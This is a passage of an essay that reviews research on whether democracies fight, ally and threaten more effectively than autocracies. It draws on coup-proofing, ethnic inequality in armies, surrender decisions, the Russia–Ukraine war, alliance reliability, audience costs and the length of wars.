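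The reversal depends on the culture measure, which covers very few countries. Its two most important categories are the United States fighting Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and Israel fighting its Arab neighbors. Biddle and Long accept that something else about these countries could be responsible. In addition, 85 percent of the battles in the database involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Once the model accounts for Israel's wars and America's wars in Asia, much of what remains is battles between the Western Allies and Nazi Germany. The apparent harm from democracy may therefore largely reflect how well the German army fought.

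Biddle and Long call the thesis that democracy makes armies more effective "unresolved" because the data cannot establish what causes what. As with wealth, if democracy leads to better schools and fewer coups, holding these constant hides part of democracy's benefit. But if educated countries with obedient armies find it easier to become democracies, democracy may add nothing to their military effectiveness.

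Later work casts doubt on the simple version of the thesis that democracies fight better. Researchers calculated loss ratios for wars from 1816 to 1990, put them into Reiter and Stam's statistical model, and found that democracies did not fight significantly better either as initiators or as targets. Wealth seems to matter more. Across hundreds of battles from 1898 to 1987, armies from richer countries regularly fought better than those from poorer ones.

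### How coup-proofing weakens an army

The coups in Biddle and Long's data reflect a deeper problem. An army strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy can also overthrow the government, and many autocrats have more reason to fear their own officers than any neighbor. They respond with coup-proofing, which usually starts with promotions. They promote relatives, old friends and members of their own ethnic group, and remove talented commanders whom the troops might follow. Stalin's purge of 1937–38 removed more than 30,000 officers and killed three of the five marshals. The Red Army performed dismally in Finland soon afterward, though it had also planned badly for a winter war in the forest.

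Rulers then split the command. They create a guard force to watch the regular army, have several generals report directly to the ruler, and forbid officers to communicate with neighboring units except through the capital. These measures make both plots against the ruler and attacks on an enemy hard to organize.

They also restrict training. A large exercise brings together thousands of soldiers, gives them ammunition and lets their officers practice moving them quickly, which is also what a coup requires. Units therefore train separately or follow a script. Finally, informers in the ranks discourage officers from admitting mistakes, so the army has trouble learning from its exercises or battles.

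The damage is greatest in complicated operations. Suppose an attack works only if the artillery, engineers, tanks and infantry all do their part on time. If each does so 90 percent of the time, the attack works about 66 percent of the time. If poor training and split commands reduce each to 70 percent, it works only 24 percent of the time. Such an army may still defend a trench well, because that takes much less coordination. But when an enemy breaks through, the defending commanders may have to wait for permission to move, and a general who expects to be imprisoned for failure has little reason to move without it.

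### Autocracies that can afford a good army

Not all autocrats need to do this. In *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that autocracies which face little risk of a coup and have ambitious goals abroad can adopt the effective practices people usually associate with democracies. She compares promotions, training, command and the handling of information in North Vietnam with those in South Vietnam, and those in Iran with those in Iraq.

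Comparing the two Vietnamese armies is especially useful because they came from the same people and much the same culture. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, who had survived a coup attempt in 1960, promoted loyal officers, divided their authority and discouraged them from taking casualties. At Ap Bac in January 1963, about 350 Viet Cong held off a South Vietnamese force several times larger that had helicopters and armored vehicles, then slipped away at night. Diem's own generals overthrew and killed him that November. North Vietnam's leaders controlled their army through a united communist party and had little to fear from it, so they could let it rehearse attacks thoroughly and give commanders more freedom.

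Iraq shows that a single dictator can change course. Bharadvaj and Woods note that in 1980 Iraq had serious internal problems and few serious external threats. Saddam Hussein had organized the army to prevent coups. Iraq invaded Iran that September and soon stalled. Iran's new rulers were also busy guarding against coups, and Thaler (2023) concludes that only the invaders' hesitancy saved them. They later corrected the mistake.

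*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) uses declassified documents and newer histories to show that the Iraqi army improved late in the Iran-Iraq War because Saddam Hussein's view of the threats had changed. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he expanded the Republican Guard, allowed large rehearsals and gave his generals more room to make decisions. In April 1988 the army retook Faw in less than two days. Better organization was only part of the reason, because Iraq also had far more tanks than Iran by then and used poison gas. But Saddam was an unconstrained dictator throughout, so regime type cannot explain the improvement.

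In Talmadge's account, democracy can indirectly help an army fight well. Elections give ambitious people a safer way to take power, and a government that most people accept as legitimate has less reason to fear its army. Where democracy has these effects, coup-proofing is unnecessary. A stable ruling party can achieve the same thing, at least for a time. China's Communist Party has controlled its army since 1949 without a successful coup, which suggests a force more like North Vietnam's than Saddam's in 1980. Xi Jinping's purges suggest the opposite. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's top general and one of the few with combat experience. Outsiders do not know whether the reason was corruption or distrust, but other officers may conclude that it is safer to show loyalty than to speak candidly.

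### Lyall's study of unequal armies

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) argues instead that armies fight badly when the state mistreats some of the groups its soldiers come from. Lyall tested this with Project Mars, a dataset of 250 conventional wars since 1800. It has more than twice as many wars as the Correlates of War list and includes many non-Western states that earlier studies left out, such as the Khanate of Kokand in Central Asia.

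His measure of military inequality multiplies each ethnic group's share of the army by a score for how the state treated that group before the war, and adds up the results:

military inequality = sum of (share of the army × treatment score)

The treatment score is 0 for full equality, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for collective violence by the state. If 60 percent of an army's soldiers come from a group with full equality, 30 percent from one that faces discrimination and 10 percent from one the state has attacked, the result is 0 + 0.15 + 0.10, or 0.25.

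Lyall found that more unequal armies had higher rates of desertion and defection, suffered heavier casualties relative to their enemies, and more often used force to keep their own troops fighting. Soldiers whom the state has abused have less reason to risk their lives for it, and groups that distrust each other cooperate poorly under fire. Commanders who know this may stick to simple tactics and place armed units behind their own lines to stop soldiers from fleeing. Those tactics get more soldiers killed, including soldiers from the favored group.

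In the mid-nineteenth century, Morocco lost a war to Spain and Kokand lost to Russia. Lyall compares them because they were similar in many ways but Kokand's army was much more unequal. Morocco's army held together better in defeat. Neither country was democratic, so elections cannot explain the difference.

This suggests that equal treatment matters more than elections, at least for keeping an army together. An autocracy can treat its ethnic groups fairly equally, while voters in a democracy can support discrimination for generations. The United States fought the Second World War with a segregated army, but its score on Lyall's measure would still be low, because Black Americans made up only about a tenth of the soldiers, and 0.1 × 0.5 is 0.05. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much better those soldiers might have fought with equal treatment. A state can also lower its score by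 keeping a mistreated group out of the army altogether, even though that leaves it with fewer soldiers.

Inequality and coup-proofing are also hard to separate, since a ruler who fills the officer corps with one ethnic group both guards against coups and makes the army less equal. Unequal armies don't always collapse. Most of Saddam's infantry were Shiite Arabs serving a Sunni-dominated regime, and Iran expected many of them to change sides. But most kept fighting, partly from Iraqi or Arab patriotism and partly because the regime shot deserters.

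### When soldiers surrender

Some striking examples support the claim that enemies surrender more readily to democracies. In the spring of 1945, hundreds of thousands of German soldiers fled west to be captured by the Americans or British rather than the Soviets. Democracies treat prisoners better on average than autocracies do, though not always well, as the abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq showed. Fewer than a quarter of the autocracies that have fought other states since 1900 treated their prisoners even fairly well.

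Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End*, think studies of surrender have paid too much attention to the type of state. A regime stays the same from one week to the next, while units of the same army may fight to the last in one battle and give up in another. A soldier's choice depends heavily on what the others will do, because fighting on is pointless if everyone else is leaving. In their model, a soldier gains something from fighting only if enough comrades also fight. The soldier should keep fighting if:

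chance that the unit holds > (cost of fighting − cost of giving up) ÷ benefit of holding

Suppose the benefit is 10 if the unit holds, the cost of fighting is 8 and the cost of giving up is 3. The soldier will fight if the unit has a better than even chance of holding. If the enemy is known to treat prisoners decently, the cost of giving up might fall to 1, and the soldier will fight only if the chance is above 70 percent. If commanders shoot deserters, the cost of giving up might rise to 6, and a chance above 20 percent is enough. A democracy's good treatment of prisoners can therefore make enemy soldiers less likely to fight, while an autocracy's brutality toward its own men can make them more likely to.

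When soldiers hear that others have surrendered, they think their own unit is less likely to hold, so surrender should spread. Lehmann and Zhukov found that soldiers were much more likely to surrender if others in their army, or in another army facing the same enemy, had done so recently. Their data cover 597 battles in 82 conflicts from 1939 to 2011, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Until the Bitter End*.

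Many prisoners of war never chose to surrender. *Leaving the Fight*, a history of surrender in Western warfare, observes that studies of surrender emphasize the deliberate decision to give up. At Singapore in February 1942, a British general made that decision for about 80,000 soldiers, surrendering them to the Japanese, who went on to starve and abuse them. Judging by the number of prisoners alone, a democracy's soldiers would seem to have been eager to surrender to an autocracy.

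### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both inherited the Soviet army's equipment, habits and schools, and both have well-educated soldiers. Only Ukraine had competitive elections before the invasion, so in 2022 many people saw its success as proof that free citizens fight better.

The first months of the war partly support that view. Small Ukrainian units ambushed Russian columns without waiting for detailed orders, and gunners shared targets through software that volunteers had written. American, British and Canadian trainers had spent years encouraging junior leaders to make decisions. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometers within days as Russian units fled.

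Ukrainians were also defending their homes, the motive Desch sees in Israel's early wars. Many Russian speakers in the east fought as hard as anyone, contrary to what the Kremlin seems to have expected. Lyall's theory fits this as well as the democratic theory does, because speaking Russian had not made them second-class citizens. President Zelensky grew up speaking it himself.

Some of Russia's early failure came from a plan that most of its army learned about too late to prepare for. But the command was also badly split. Russia went to war without an overall commander, and reportedly did not appoint one until April. The regular army fought alongside Chechen units of the National Guard, a force Putin had created in 2016 under his former bodyguard, and later alongside the Wagner Group, a private army that recruited tens of thousands of convicts.

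Separate forces are supposed to protect a ruler from the army, but in June 2023 Wagner, one such force, rebelled. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov and sent a column toward Moscow before calling off the rebellion. He died in a plane crash two months later. General Sergei Surovikin, who had organized Russia's defenses in southern Ukraine and had links to Wagner, lost his command. Another general, Ivan Popov, lost his command that July after complaining that his troops needed rest and better ways to find enemy artillery. A court later sentenced Popov to five years in prison for fraud, which he denied.

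Even so, the Russian army improved. Over the winter of 2022–23 it built deep minefields and trenches in the south that stopped Ukraine's main offensive the following summer. Many of the attacking Ukrainian brigades were new, had at most a few months' training, and struggled to coordinate infantry, armor and artillery. Russia then learned to drop glide bombs from beyond the reach of most air defenses. It was also the first to use large numbers of drones guided by fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop. In 2024 its defense ministry set up a drone center called Rubicon, whose teams hunt Ukrainian drone operators and supply vehicles and teach other units what works. Ukraine's many volunteers and small firms often came up with new ideas first, but Russia could sometimes spread an idea through its army faster.

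This is roughly what we would expect from Reiter and Stam's finding about long wars. Ukraine's advantage in initiative was largest at the start, before it lost many of its best junior leaders and before Russia had adapted. Talmadge's theory also helps explain the change, because it predicts that a ruler who comes to see the foreign war as the greater danger will let the army become more effective. Putin has done this only selectively, accepting technical changes more readily than generals who speak their minds.

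Russia still suffers heavy losses when it attacks, despite its new methods. In January 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000. That is roughly 2 to 2.4 Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one, but Russia has done most of the attacking, and mines and drones cause heavy losses in any army that attacks. Russia had advanced less than 70 meters a day in some of its main offensives.

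Desertion is harder to reconcile with the democratic theory. Ukraine's figure of about 200,000 soldiers absent without leave is far higher than any similar count for Russia, where journalists had found just over 20,000 criminal cases against absent or disobedient soldiers by the spring of 2025. The first figure counts soldiers and the second counts criminal cases, and Russia has reasons to hide its desertions. Still, Ukraine has had serious trouble keeping its soldiers. Many are conscripts with no date for going home, while Russia relies mainly on volunteers attracted by large payments. Russian commanders have also beaten or killed men who refused to attack, according to Russian journalists in exile. Money and fear can evidently keep an army together for years even if its soldiers have little enthusiasm for the war.

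Russia's inequality has not made its army collapse either. Men from Tuva and Buryatia, poor regions with large ethnic minorities, have died at many times the rate of men from Moscow. Poverty explains much of this gap, because the bonuses attract people who have few other ways to earn as much. Most of the dead are ethnic Russians. Even if a fifth of the army came from groups that face discrimination, it would score only 0.1 on Lyall's measure.

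Few Russian or Ukrainian soldiers have surrendered in large groups except when surrounded or taken by surprise, as several hundred Russians were when Ukraine invaded the Kursk region in August 2024. Ukraine runs a hotline for Russians who want to surrender. United Nations monitors have found that Russia tortured the great majority of the Ukrainian prisoners they interviewed, and that Ukrainians also abused some Russian prisoners, mostly soon after capture. Drones may now affect soldiers' decisions to surrender more than either side's reputation for treating prisoners does, because a soldier who tries to cross the lines may die before anyone can capture him.

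Elected leaders can also see a general as a rival. In February 2024 Zelensky replaced his commander in chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who polls showed was more trusted by Ukrainians than the president. The two had disagreed about mobilization and about why the 2023 offensive failed, so political rivalry may not have been the only reason. Zaluzhnyi became ambassador to Britain, and other Ukrainian officers could see that a general could fall out with the president and not be imprisoned.

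## Allies and credible threats

Democracies could win more wars without fighting any better if allies regularly fought beside them. They might also get their way without war if rivals took an elected leader's threats more seriously than an autocrat's.

### Why democracies might have more partners

Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2017) argue in *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory* that democracies win because they fight in larger coalitions. In *Hey China, this is why democracies beat autocracies in a fight*, a Good Authority article for general readers, they say this is because democracies tend to pursue public goods, such as open sea lanes and respect for existing borders, while autocracies tend to pursue private goods, such as territory.

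Suppose a province is worth 60 to whoever conquers it. A country gets 60 by conquering it alone but only 10 if six countries share it equally, so it has a reason to keep partners out. If an open strait is worth 20 to every country that trades through it, it is still worth 20 to each when six fight for it. But a country that stays at home can use the strait too, so the theory explains why a coalition's leader would welcome partners better than it explains why they would come. After the 1991 Gulf War, other governments covered nearly $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion the United States had spent. Much of the $54 billion came from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, two autocracies with territory of their own to protect.

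Graham and colleagues tested the theory on militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars and are far more common than wars alone. They counted each state's partners and controlled for its material capabilities and how often the opponents clashed. Democracies had more partners, and states with more partners won more often. The link was so strong, they write, that "we needn't look any farther for an explanation" of why democracies win.

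An invented example shows how counting partners can make the effect of democracy disappear:

| | Conflicts fought with partners | Win rate with partners | Win rate alone | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 70% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Autocracies | 30% | 80% | 50% | 59% |

Democracies win 12 percentage points more often than autocracies overall, but no more often than autocracies with the same number of partners. Democracy would still explain the extra victories if it attracts the partners.

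However, partners may join a side because it is already winning. Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, largely to qualify for the conference that founded the United Nations. Graham and colleagues partly address this problem by analyzing states that joined later separately from those that were in the conflict from the start.

Their conclusion also conflicts with that of Reiter and Stam, who accounted for allies' strength in their model and rejected the idea that democracies win because they have stronger allies. The two studies may disagree because one counts partners while the other measures their military strength. A small partner that lends an airfield raises the count but adds almost nothing to measured strength. Most disputes also end without a war, and having many partners may be more useful for making an opponent back down than for defeating its army.

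### Democratic and autocratic partners

According to Philip Primer's summary for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Choi's *The Power of Democratic Cooperation* (2003) found that a state's chance of winning a war rose with each democratic partner and fell with each nondemocratic one. Veto players such as parliaments make it hard for a leader to abandon an ally when a war goes badly. Open politics also lets partners see what a government is likely to do, so they trust it more.

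Choi's main historical example is the Second World War. Britain and the United States set up a joint military staff in early 1942 and often put their forces under a single commander. Neither had a similar arrangement with the Soviet Union. In August 1944 Stalin refused to let Western aircraft land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies to Polish insurgents in Warsaw, and did not relent for weeks.

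But Desch's main objection is that the least cooperative ally did most of the fighting in Europe. He finds that a purely democratic alliance won only one war on the standard list, the Sinai War of 1956, and he doubts even that one because the United States made Israel give back the territory it had captured. Such alliances were also rare. He cites data showing that they made up about 3 percent of alliances in 1920–39 and 11 percent in 1946–65, and he attributes the increase to the Soviet threat. If a third of all states were democracies and states allied in pairs at random, about 11 percent of the pairs would be purely democratic, so even the later figure is weak evidence that democracies seek each other out.

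Democracies also have reasons to prefer autocratic partners. Desch cites one argument that autocracies keep secrets better, and another that friendly democracies do less than their share because each expects the others to make up the difference.

Choi's result for autocratic partners does not necessarily mean they do harm. A state in a desperate war takes whatever help it can get, as Britain did when Winston Churchill welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally on the day Germany invaded it. If states in hard wars take on more autocratic partners, those partners will be on the losing side more often even when they improve its chances.

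The Battle of France is a hard case for the claim that democracies are reliable partners. Belgium stayed neutral and refused to admit French and British troops until Germany attacked. King Leopold surrendered the Belgian army in late May 1940 against his ministers' advice. France and Britain had promised each other in March not to make a separate peace. In June the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted to continue the war from abroad, but much of his cabinet did not. He resigned, and his successor, Philippe Pétain, asked Germany for an armistice. Veto players in the cabinet helped take France out of the war, though few governments of any kind would have fought on after losing their capital and most of their army.

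### Whether democracies keep their commitments

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that over 200 years, when war triggered their alliance obligations, states honored about two-thirds of them. The rate was lower after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. The Norwegian defense research institute FFI (2023) notes that other recent studies also found low rates. One found that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since the Second World War.

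That finding may understate how reliable alliances are, because studies like these can count only the alliances that a war has tested. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and that aggressors can usually tell which ones. They attack members of 5 percent of the reliable alliances and 40 percent of the unreliable ones. Allies will then keep four promises and break eight, a rate of 33 percent, although 80 percent of the alliances were reliable. No country has attacked Japan since it signed its defense treaty with the United States, so these studies don't count the treaty's apparent success.

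Researchers disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds found in a 2003 article that democracies were less likely to violate their alliances in wartime. The following year, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. Gartzke also helped develop the coalition-size theory, so he thinks democracies attract more partners but may let them down. Desch prefers a study by Kurt Gaubatz, which he reads as showing only that democracies are no worse than other states at making lasting commitments.

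Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that democracies can be unreliable allies because their policies keep changing. The government that signed a treaty may be out of office when an ally needs help, and voters who liked the alliance in peacetime may not want to fight for it. In a 2009 article, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that a new leader who relied on different supporters from the last one made an autocracy more likely to break its alliances, but had no clear effect on democracies.

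Democracies could therefore be more reliable allies even though they change governments more often. Suppose a democracy changes its government eight times in forty years, with a 2 percent chance each time that the new one abandons an ally. An autocracy changes leaders twice in that period, but the chance is 15 percent each time. Over the forty years, the democracy has a 15 percent chance of abandoning the ally and the autocracy a 28 percent chance.

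Democracies may also have a good record of keeping their promises partly because they promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that elected leaders expect serious consequences for breaking an agreement, and so design agreements that they can probably keep. In treaties from 1815 to 2003, democracies were more likely to promise only to consult each other, or to limit when they would have to fight. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, commits each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked.

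Veto players do not always protect an alliance. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case a year later. Congress partly made up for the loss of the treaty by passing a law that provides for arms sales to Taiwan. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without its approval, but Congress can't make a president send troops to defend an ally.

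In *Book Project Summary*, an outline of a book in progress, Alley argues that a democracy's reliability depends on its economic, security and political elites. When enough of them support an alliance, they help its defenders win office and restrain its critics. When that coalition is weak, a new leader or a shift in public opinion can put the alliance at risk. This could help explain the conflicting averages, since the same country's reliability might vary from decade to decade.

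### Audience costs and the opposition's signal

A leader who has no intention of fighting still has a reason to threaten war, so rivals have trouble telling real threats from bluffs. The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1994 article that a public threat is more believable if the leader would suffer for abandoning it. An audience cost is the political price a leader pays at home for making a threat and backing down. Bluffing is worthwhile only if:

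chance the rival gives way × value of the concession > chance it refuses × audience cost

Suppose the concession is worth 10 and the rival gives way 60 percent of the time. A bluff then gains the leader 4 on average if the audience cost is 5, but loses 2 on average if it is 20. A rival can therefore assume that a leader facing the higher audience cost is less likely to be bluffing.

Audience costs can also turn a bluff into a real threat. A leader who would lose 8 from war and 5 from backing down will back down, but will fight if backing down would mean losing 20. A rival who understands this may give way, but if the rival refuses, the leader ends up in a war they would have avoided by staying silent.

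Fearon thought that elected leaders generally face higher audience costs. Survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007 support part of this argument. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Desch doubts that audience costs help democracies much in practice. He notes that voters pay little attention to foreign affairs, that their support for a foreign commitment can vanish quickly, and that leaders can often explain away a broken promise.

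Voters may also dislike the threatened war more than the retreat. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, most Americans opposed air strikes, and Congress seemed unlikely to approve them. Obama accepted a deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. The threat achieved something, but it is hard to attribute that to Obama's fear of public anger if he backed down, because he might have lost more support by carrying out the threat than by dropping it.

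Kenneth Schultz, who co-wrote *The Democratic Advantage*, proposed a different reason to believe democratic threats. Opposition parties want to win office, and they often know enough about the government's position to tell when it is weak. If they think the government is bluffing or heading into an unpopular war, they gain by criticizing it. When they support the threat, a rival should conclude that it is probably serious.

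Suppose a government makes a threat, and its rival thinks it is equally likely to fight or to be bluffing. The opposition supports 80 percent of real threats and 20 percent of bluffs. The chance that the government will fight rises from 50 to 80 percent if the opposition supports the threat and falls to 20 percent if it objects.

One of Schultz's examples is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain demanded that a French expedition leave a fort on the upper Nile. Leaders of the Liberal opposition publicly supported the government, and France withdrew. Britain also had a much stronger navy, so France might have withdrawn anyway.

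The opposition's support is uninformative if the opposition behaves the same way whatever the government intends. If patriotism makes it support 80 percent of bluffs as well as 80 percent of genuine threats, its support leaves the probability that a threat is genuine at 50 percent. An opposition that attacks everything a president does is just as uninformative, so the argument is weaker for a country as polarized as the United States.

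### Better data on threats

Early statistical studies seemed to confirm that democracies make more effective threats. In a 2012 article, *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Todd Sechser and Alexander Downes, the critic of Reiter and Stam, re-examined the two datasets that most of these studies had used. They found few successful democratic threats and few threats of any kind, partly because a militarized dispute can involve no demand at all, as when a patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler.

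The usual measure of success was also misleading. In many studies, a threat counted as successful if the target did not respond with military action. By that standard, seizing a trawler succeeds if the trawler's government only protests. The Cuban missile crisis would count as a failure for the United States because Soviet forces responded militarily, even though the Soviet Union removed its missiles.

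Downes and Sechser then used a dataset that Sechser had built for the purpose. It contains more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state backed a demand with a threat of force, and it records whether the target complied. Democracies were no more successful than other states.

This is much better evidence about threats than the earlier studies had, but it does not show that audience costs are imaginary. If a rival expects a democracy to carry out its threats, it may give way before the democracy makes one, and that success will not appear in the data. A credible threat can also fail, because a ruler who has to give up territory or power may prefer to fight, or may fear that giving in will invite further demands. The United States made demands of Iraq in 1990, Serbia in 1999, the Taliban in 2001 and Iraq again in 2003. All refused, and the United States attacked each time.

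Autocrats can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argued in a 2008 article that a leader's threats are credible if people at home are able and willing to punish a retreat, and foreigners can see this. She found that most types of autocracy made threats about as successfully as democracies, while personal dictatorships did worse. But she measured success by whether the target responded militarily, the same measure that Downes and Sechser criticize. All three researchers agree that democracies have no general advantage in making threats, but the evidence that party-run autocracies do better than personal dictatorships is less secure.

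China may meet Weeks's first two conditions better than the third, because outsiders can see little of its elite politics. Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that the Chinese government can use nationalist protests to signal resolve instead. It allowed protests in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, and they made concessions visibly risky. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, it prevented protests, which made the dispute easier to settle.

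### Strains among the United States and its allies

The war in Ukraine seemed to support the coalition argument strongly at first, but less so from March 2025. Atlantic Council's *Why democracies stick together* (2025) observed that the coalition supporting Ukraine consisted entirely of democracies, while Russia's supporters were all nondemocracies. In March 2025, the month the report came out, the United States suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week to put pressure on Ukraine. New American aid then fell sharply, and European governments paid for much of the support that followed.

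Counting partners also exaggerates Ukraine's advantage. Ukraine had many more partners than Russia, but by early 2025 none of the governments supporting it had sent combat units. North Korea had by then sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for Russia and was willing to take heavy casualties.

In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, and withdrew the threat within days. The following month the United States went to war with Iran alongside Israel, without the large coalition it had led in 1991. The public-goods theory can explain the difference. In 1991 the United States was restoring a border that most governments wanted to protect. Many allies in 2026 did not think the war served a shared interest, and the war led to the closing of a strait they had been using.

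If so, democracies do not get large coalitions automatically. American elections were competitive in both periods, but the country's aims and its treatment of its allies had changed. Checks on the president offered only partial protection, since Congress had made it harder to leave NATO but had not stopped a president from threatening NATO's members.

Autocratic patrons can disappoint their partners too. Russia did not save Bashar al-Assad when rebels overthrew his government in Syria in December 2024. Brookings' *Ukraine, Iran, and the strains on Russian and American power* (2026) concludes that the wars in Ukraine and Iran show partners of Russia and the United States the danger of relying too heavily on one powerful state.

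The United States still has defense treaties with about fifty countries, while its main rival, China, has one, with North Korea. Many of the American allies are rich, and some control technology that the United States cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment covered by allied export controls. Allies who trust Washington less may spend more on their own forces and cooperate more with each other, as European governments have begun to do. That could leave the democracies stronger as a group but make it harder for an American president to count on them in a particular crisis.

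## Long wars and wars against insurgents

George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff in the Second World War, said that "a democracy cannot fight a Seven Years War." Although he had just helped a democracy win a long war, later research partly supports his claim.

Earlier studies had mostly asked who won. Bennett and Stam (1998), in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, also modeled how long wars lasted, estimating how the chances of victory, defeat, a draw or continued fighting changed over time. In wars between states from 1816 to 1990, democracies were more likely than autocracies to win early on. After roughly 18 months, the advantage shifted to autocracies, and democracies became far more likely than autocracies to give up and more willing to accept a draw or a defeat.

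Keisuke Nakao's *Democratic victory and war duration*, in a 2022 draft, shows the same pattern in a simple count of the 33 wars that democracies fought between 1816 and 2007:

| Length of war | Wins | Draws | Losses | Became another type of war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| 18 months or more | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Democracies won 77 percent of the short wars but only three of the seven long ones, or 43 percent. With so few long wars, democracies would win three or fewer about one time in ten even if length had no effect on winning. Their three victories include both world wars, and their two defeats, in Vietnam and Laos, were part of the same American struggle in Indochina.

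The United States took part in all three of the long wars since 1945 (Korea, Vietnam and Laos) and won none of them. The recent pattern may therefore have less to do with democracy than with the United States' ability to fight for years in places that matter little to its survival. The count leaves out the years of fighting that followed the invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003.

### Three explanations for the pattern

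The usual explanation is that voters accept the early losses but turn against the leader as the death toll rises, so the leader settles for less.

Another possibility is that hard wars last longer. An army that is much stronger than its enemy usually wins soon, so most wars still going on after two years are hard ones. For example, a country might fight 100 wars, 70 of them easy and 30 hard. Each year, 80 percent of the remaining easy wars end, always in victory, and 20 percent of the remaining hard wars end, half of them in victory. The country would win 95 percent of the wars that end in the first year but only 56 percent of those that end in the fourth, even if its voters and soldiers stayed as determined as ever.

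That would be true of any kind of state. The third explanation applies mainly to democracies, whose leaders may choose wars they expect to be short. If so, a long war usually means their original plan failed. An autocrat who planned for a long war may be in a better position after two years than an elected leader who planned for six weeks. A 2004 study by Branislav Slantchev, cited by Reiter in Ball and colleagues, found that democracies win because they start short wars.

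Bennett and Stam's comparison with autocracies makes it less likely that hard wars explain everything, since autocracies fight hard wars too. The comparison does not rule out the third explanation, because democracies' long wars may be unusually bad.

Nakao's article, published in its final form in 2025, starts from this kind of selection and asks what else might be going on. It uses game theory, not a new statistical test. A democracy and an autocracy fight a series of battles without knowing which of them is stronger. The democracy has reason to be confident at first because it chose the war, but each indecisive battle is evidence that it was wrong. If it starts out 80 percent sure that it is stronger, and a battle is indecisive 60 percent of the time when it is and 90 percent of the time when it is not, then after T indecisive battles:

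chance that the democracy is stronger = 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 1.5^T)

This falls to 54 percent after three battles and 26 percent after six. At some point the democracy should stop fighting. The autocracy learns the same thing from these battles and becomes more willing to continue.

Nakao then adds citizens to one version of the model and soldiers to another. The citizens are optimistic at first and would punish a leader for abandoning the war's aims, so the leader may keep fighting after the war is no longer worthwhile. The idea goes back to Tocqueville and to the strategist Fred Iklé, who observed that people who propose peace in wartime risk being called traitors. In a numerical example from the 2022 draft, a democracy that would give up after 23 periods of fighting without the citizens' influence fights for 78 with it. But when Nakao slightly changes the odds of an indecisive battle, the citizens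 make the democracy give up a little sooner than it would without them.

In the other version, soldiers become less willing to carry out their missions when the quick victory they expected does not come, so the army fights worse. This fits Reiter and Stam's finding that democratic armies lose their edge in initiative and leadership over time. Here the length of the war causes the poor performance, whereas in the version about citizens, a war that is going badly lasts long because the leader cannot easily end it.

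Both versions predict that democracies will prefer fast campaigns of maneuver, while autocracies may gain from either a quick war or wearing the enemy down. Earlier studies found roughly this pattern, so *Democratic victory and war duration* concludes that both mechanisms may be at work. But because the evidence fits both, it cannot show which matters more or whether selection alone would explain the pattern.

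### Casualties and public support

John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties increased tenfold:

fall in support = 15 × log₁₀(later casualties ÷ earlier casualties)

Going from 100 casualties to 1,000 therefore reduced support as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Each early casualty reduced support more than each later one, probably because the early losses changed the minds of people whose support was weak to begin with. Scott Gartner, Gary Segura and Michael Wilkening later found that people from places that had lost more men in Vietnam were more likely to oppose the war.

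Casualties alone do not determine public support for a war. More than 400,000 Americans died in the Second World War, and most of the public still wanted to fight until Germany and Japan surrendered. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans will tolerate losses if they expect to win. Heavy losses and declining hopes of victory tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

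Even a war for national survival can exhaust people. Gallup found that the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2025, while the share who wanted negotiations as soon as possible rose from 22 to 69 percent. Ukraine nevertheless kept fighting. People can want talks without accepting whatever the enemy offers, and Russia was demanding territory that its army had not taken.

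Leaders can also continue a war long after the public has turned against it. By August 1968, more than half of Americans polled by Gallup said that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, but the last combat troops did not leave until March 1973. Falling support may therefore explain why democracies eventually quit, but it explains a change after 18 months less well.

### Why democracies lose fewer lives

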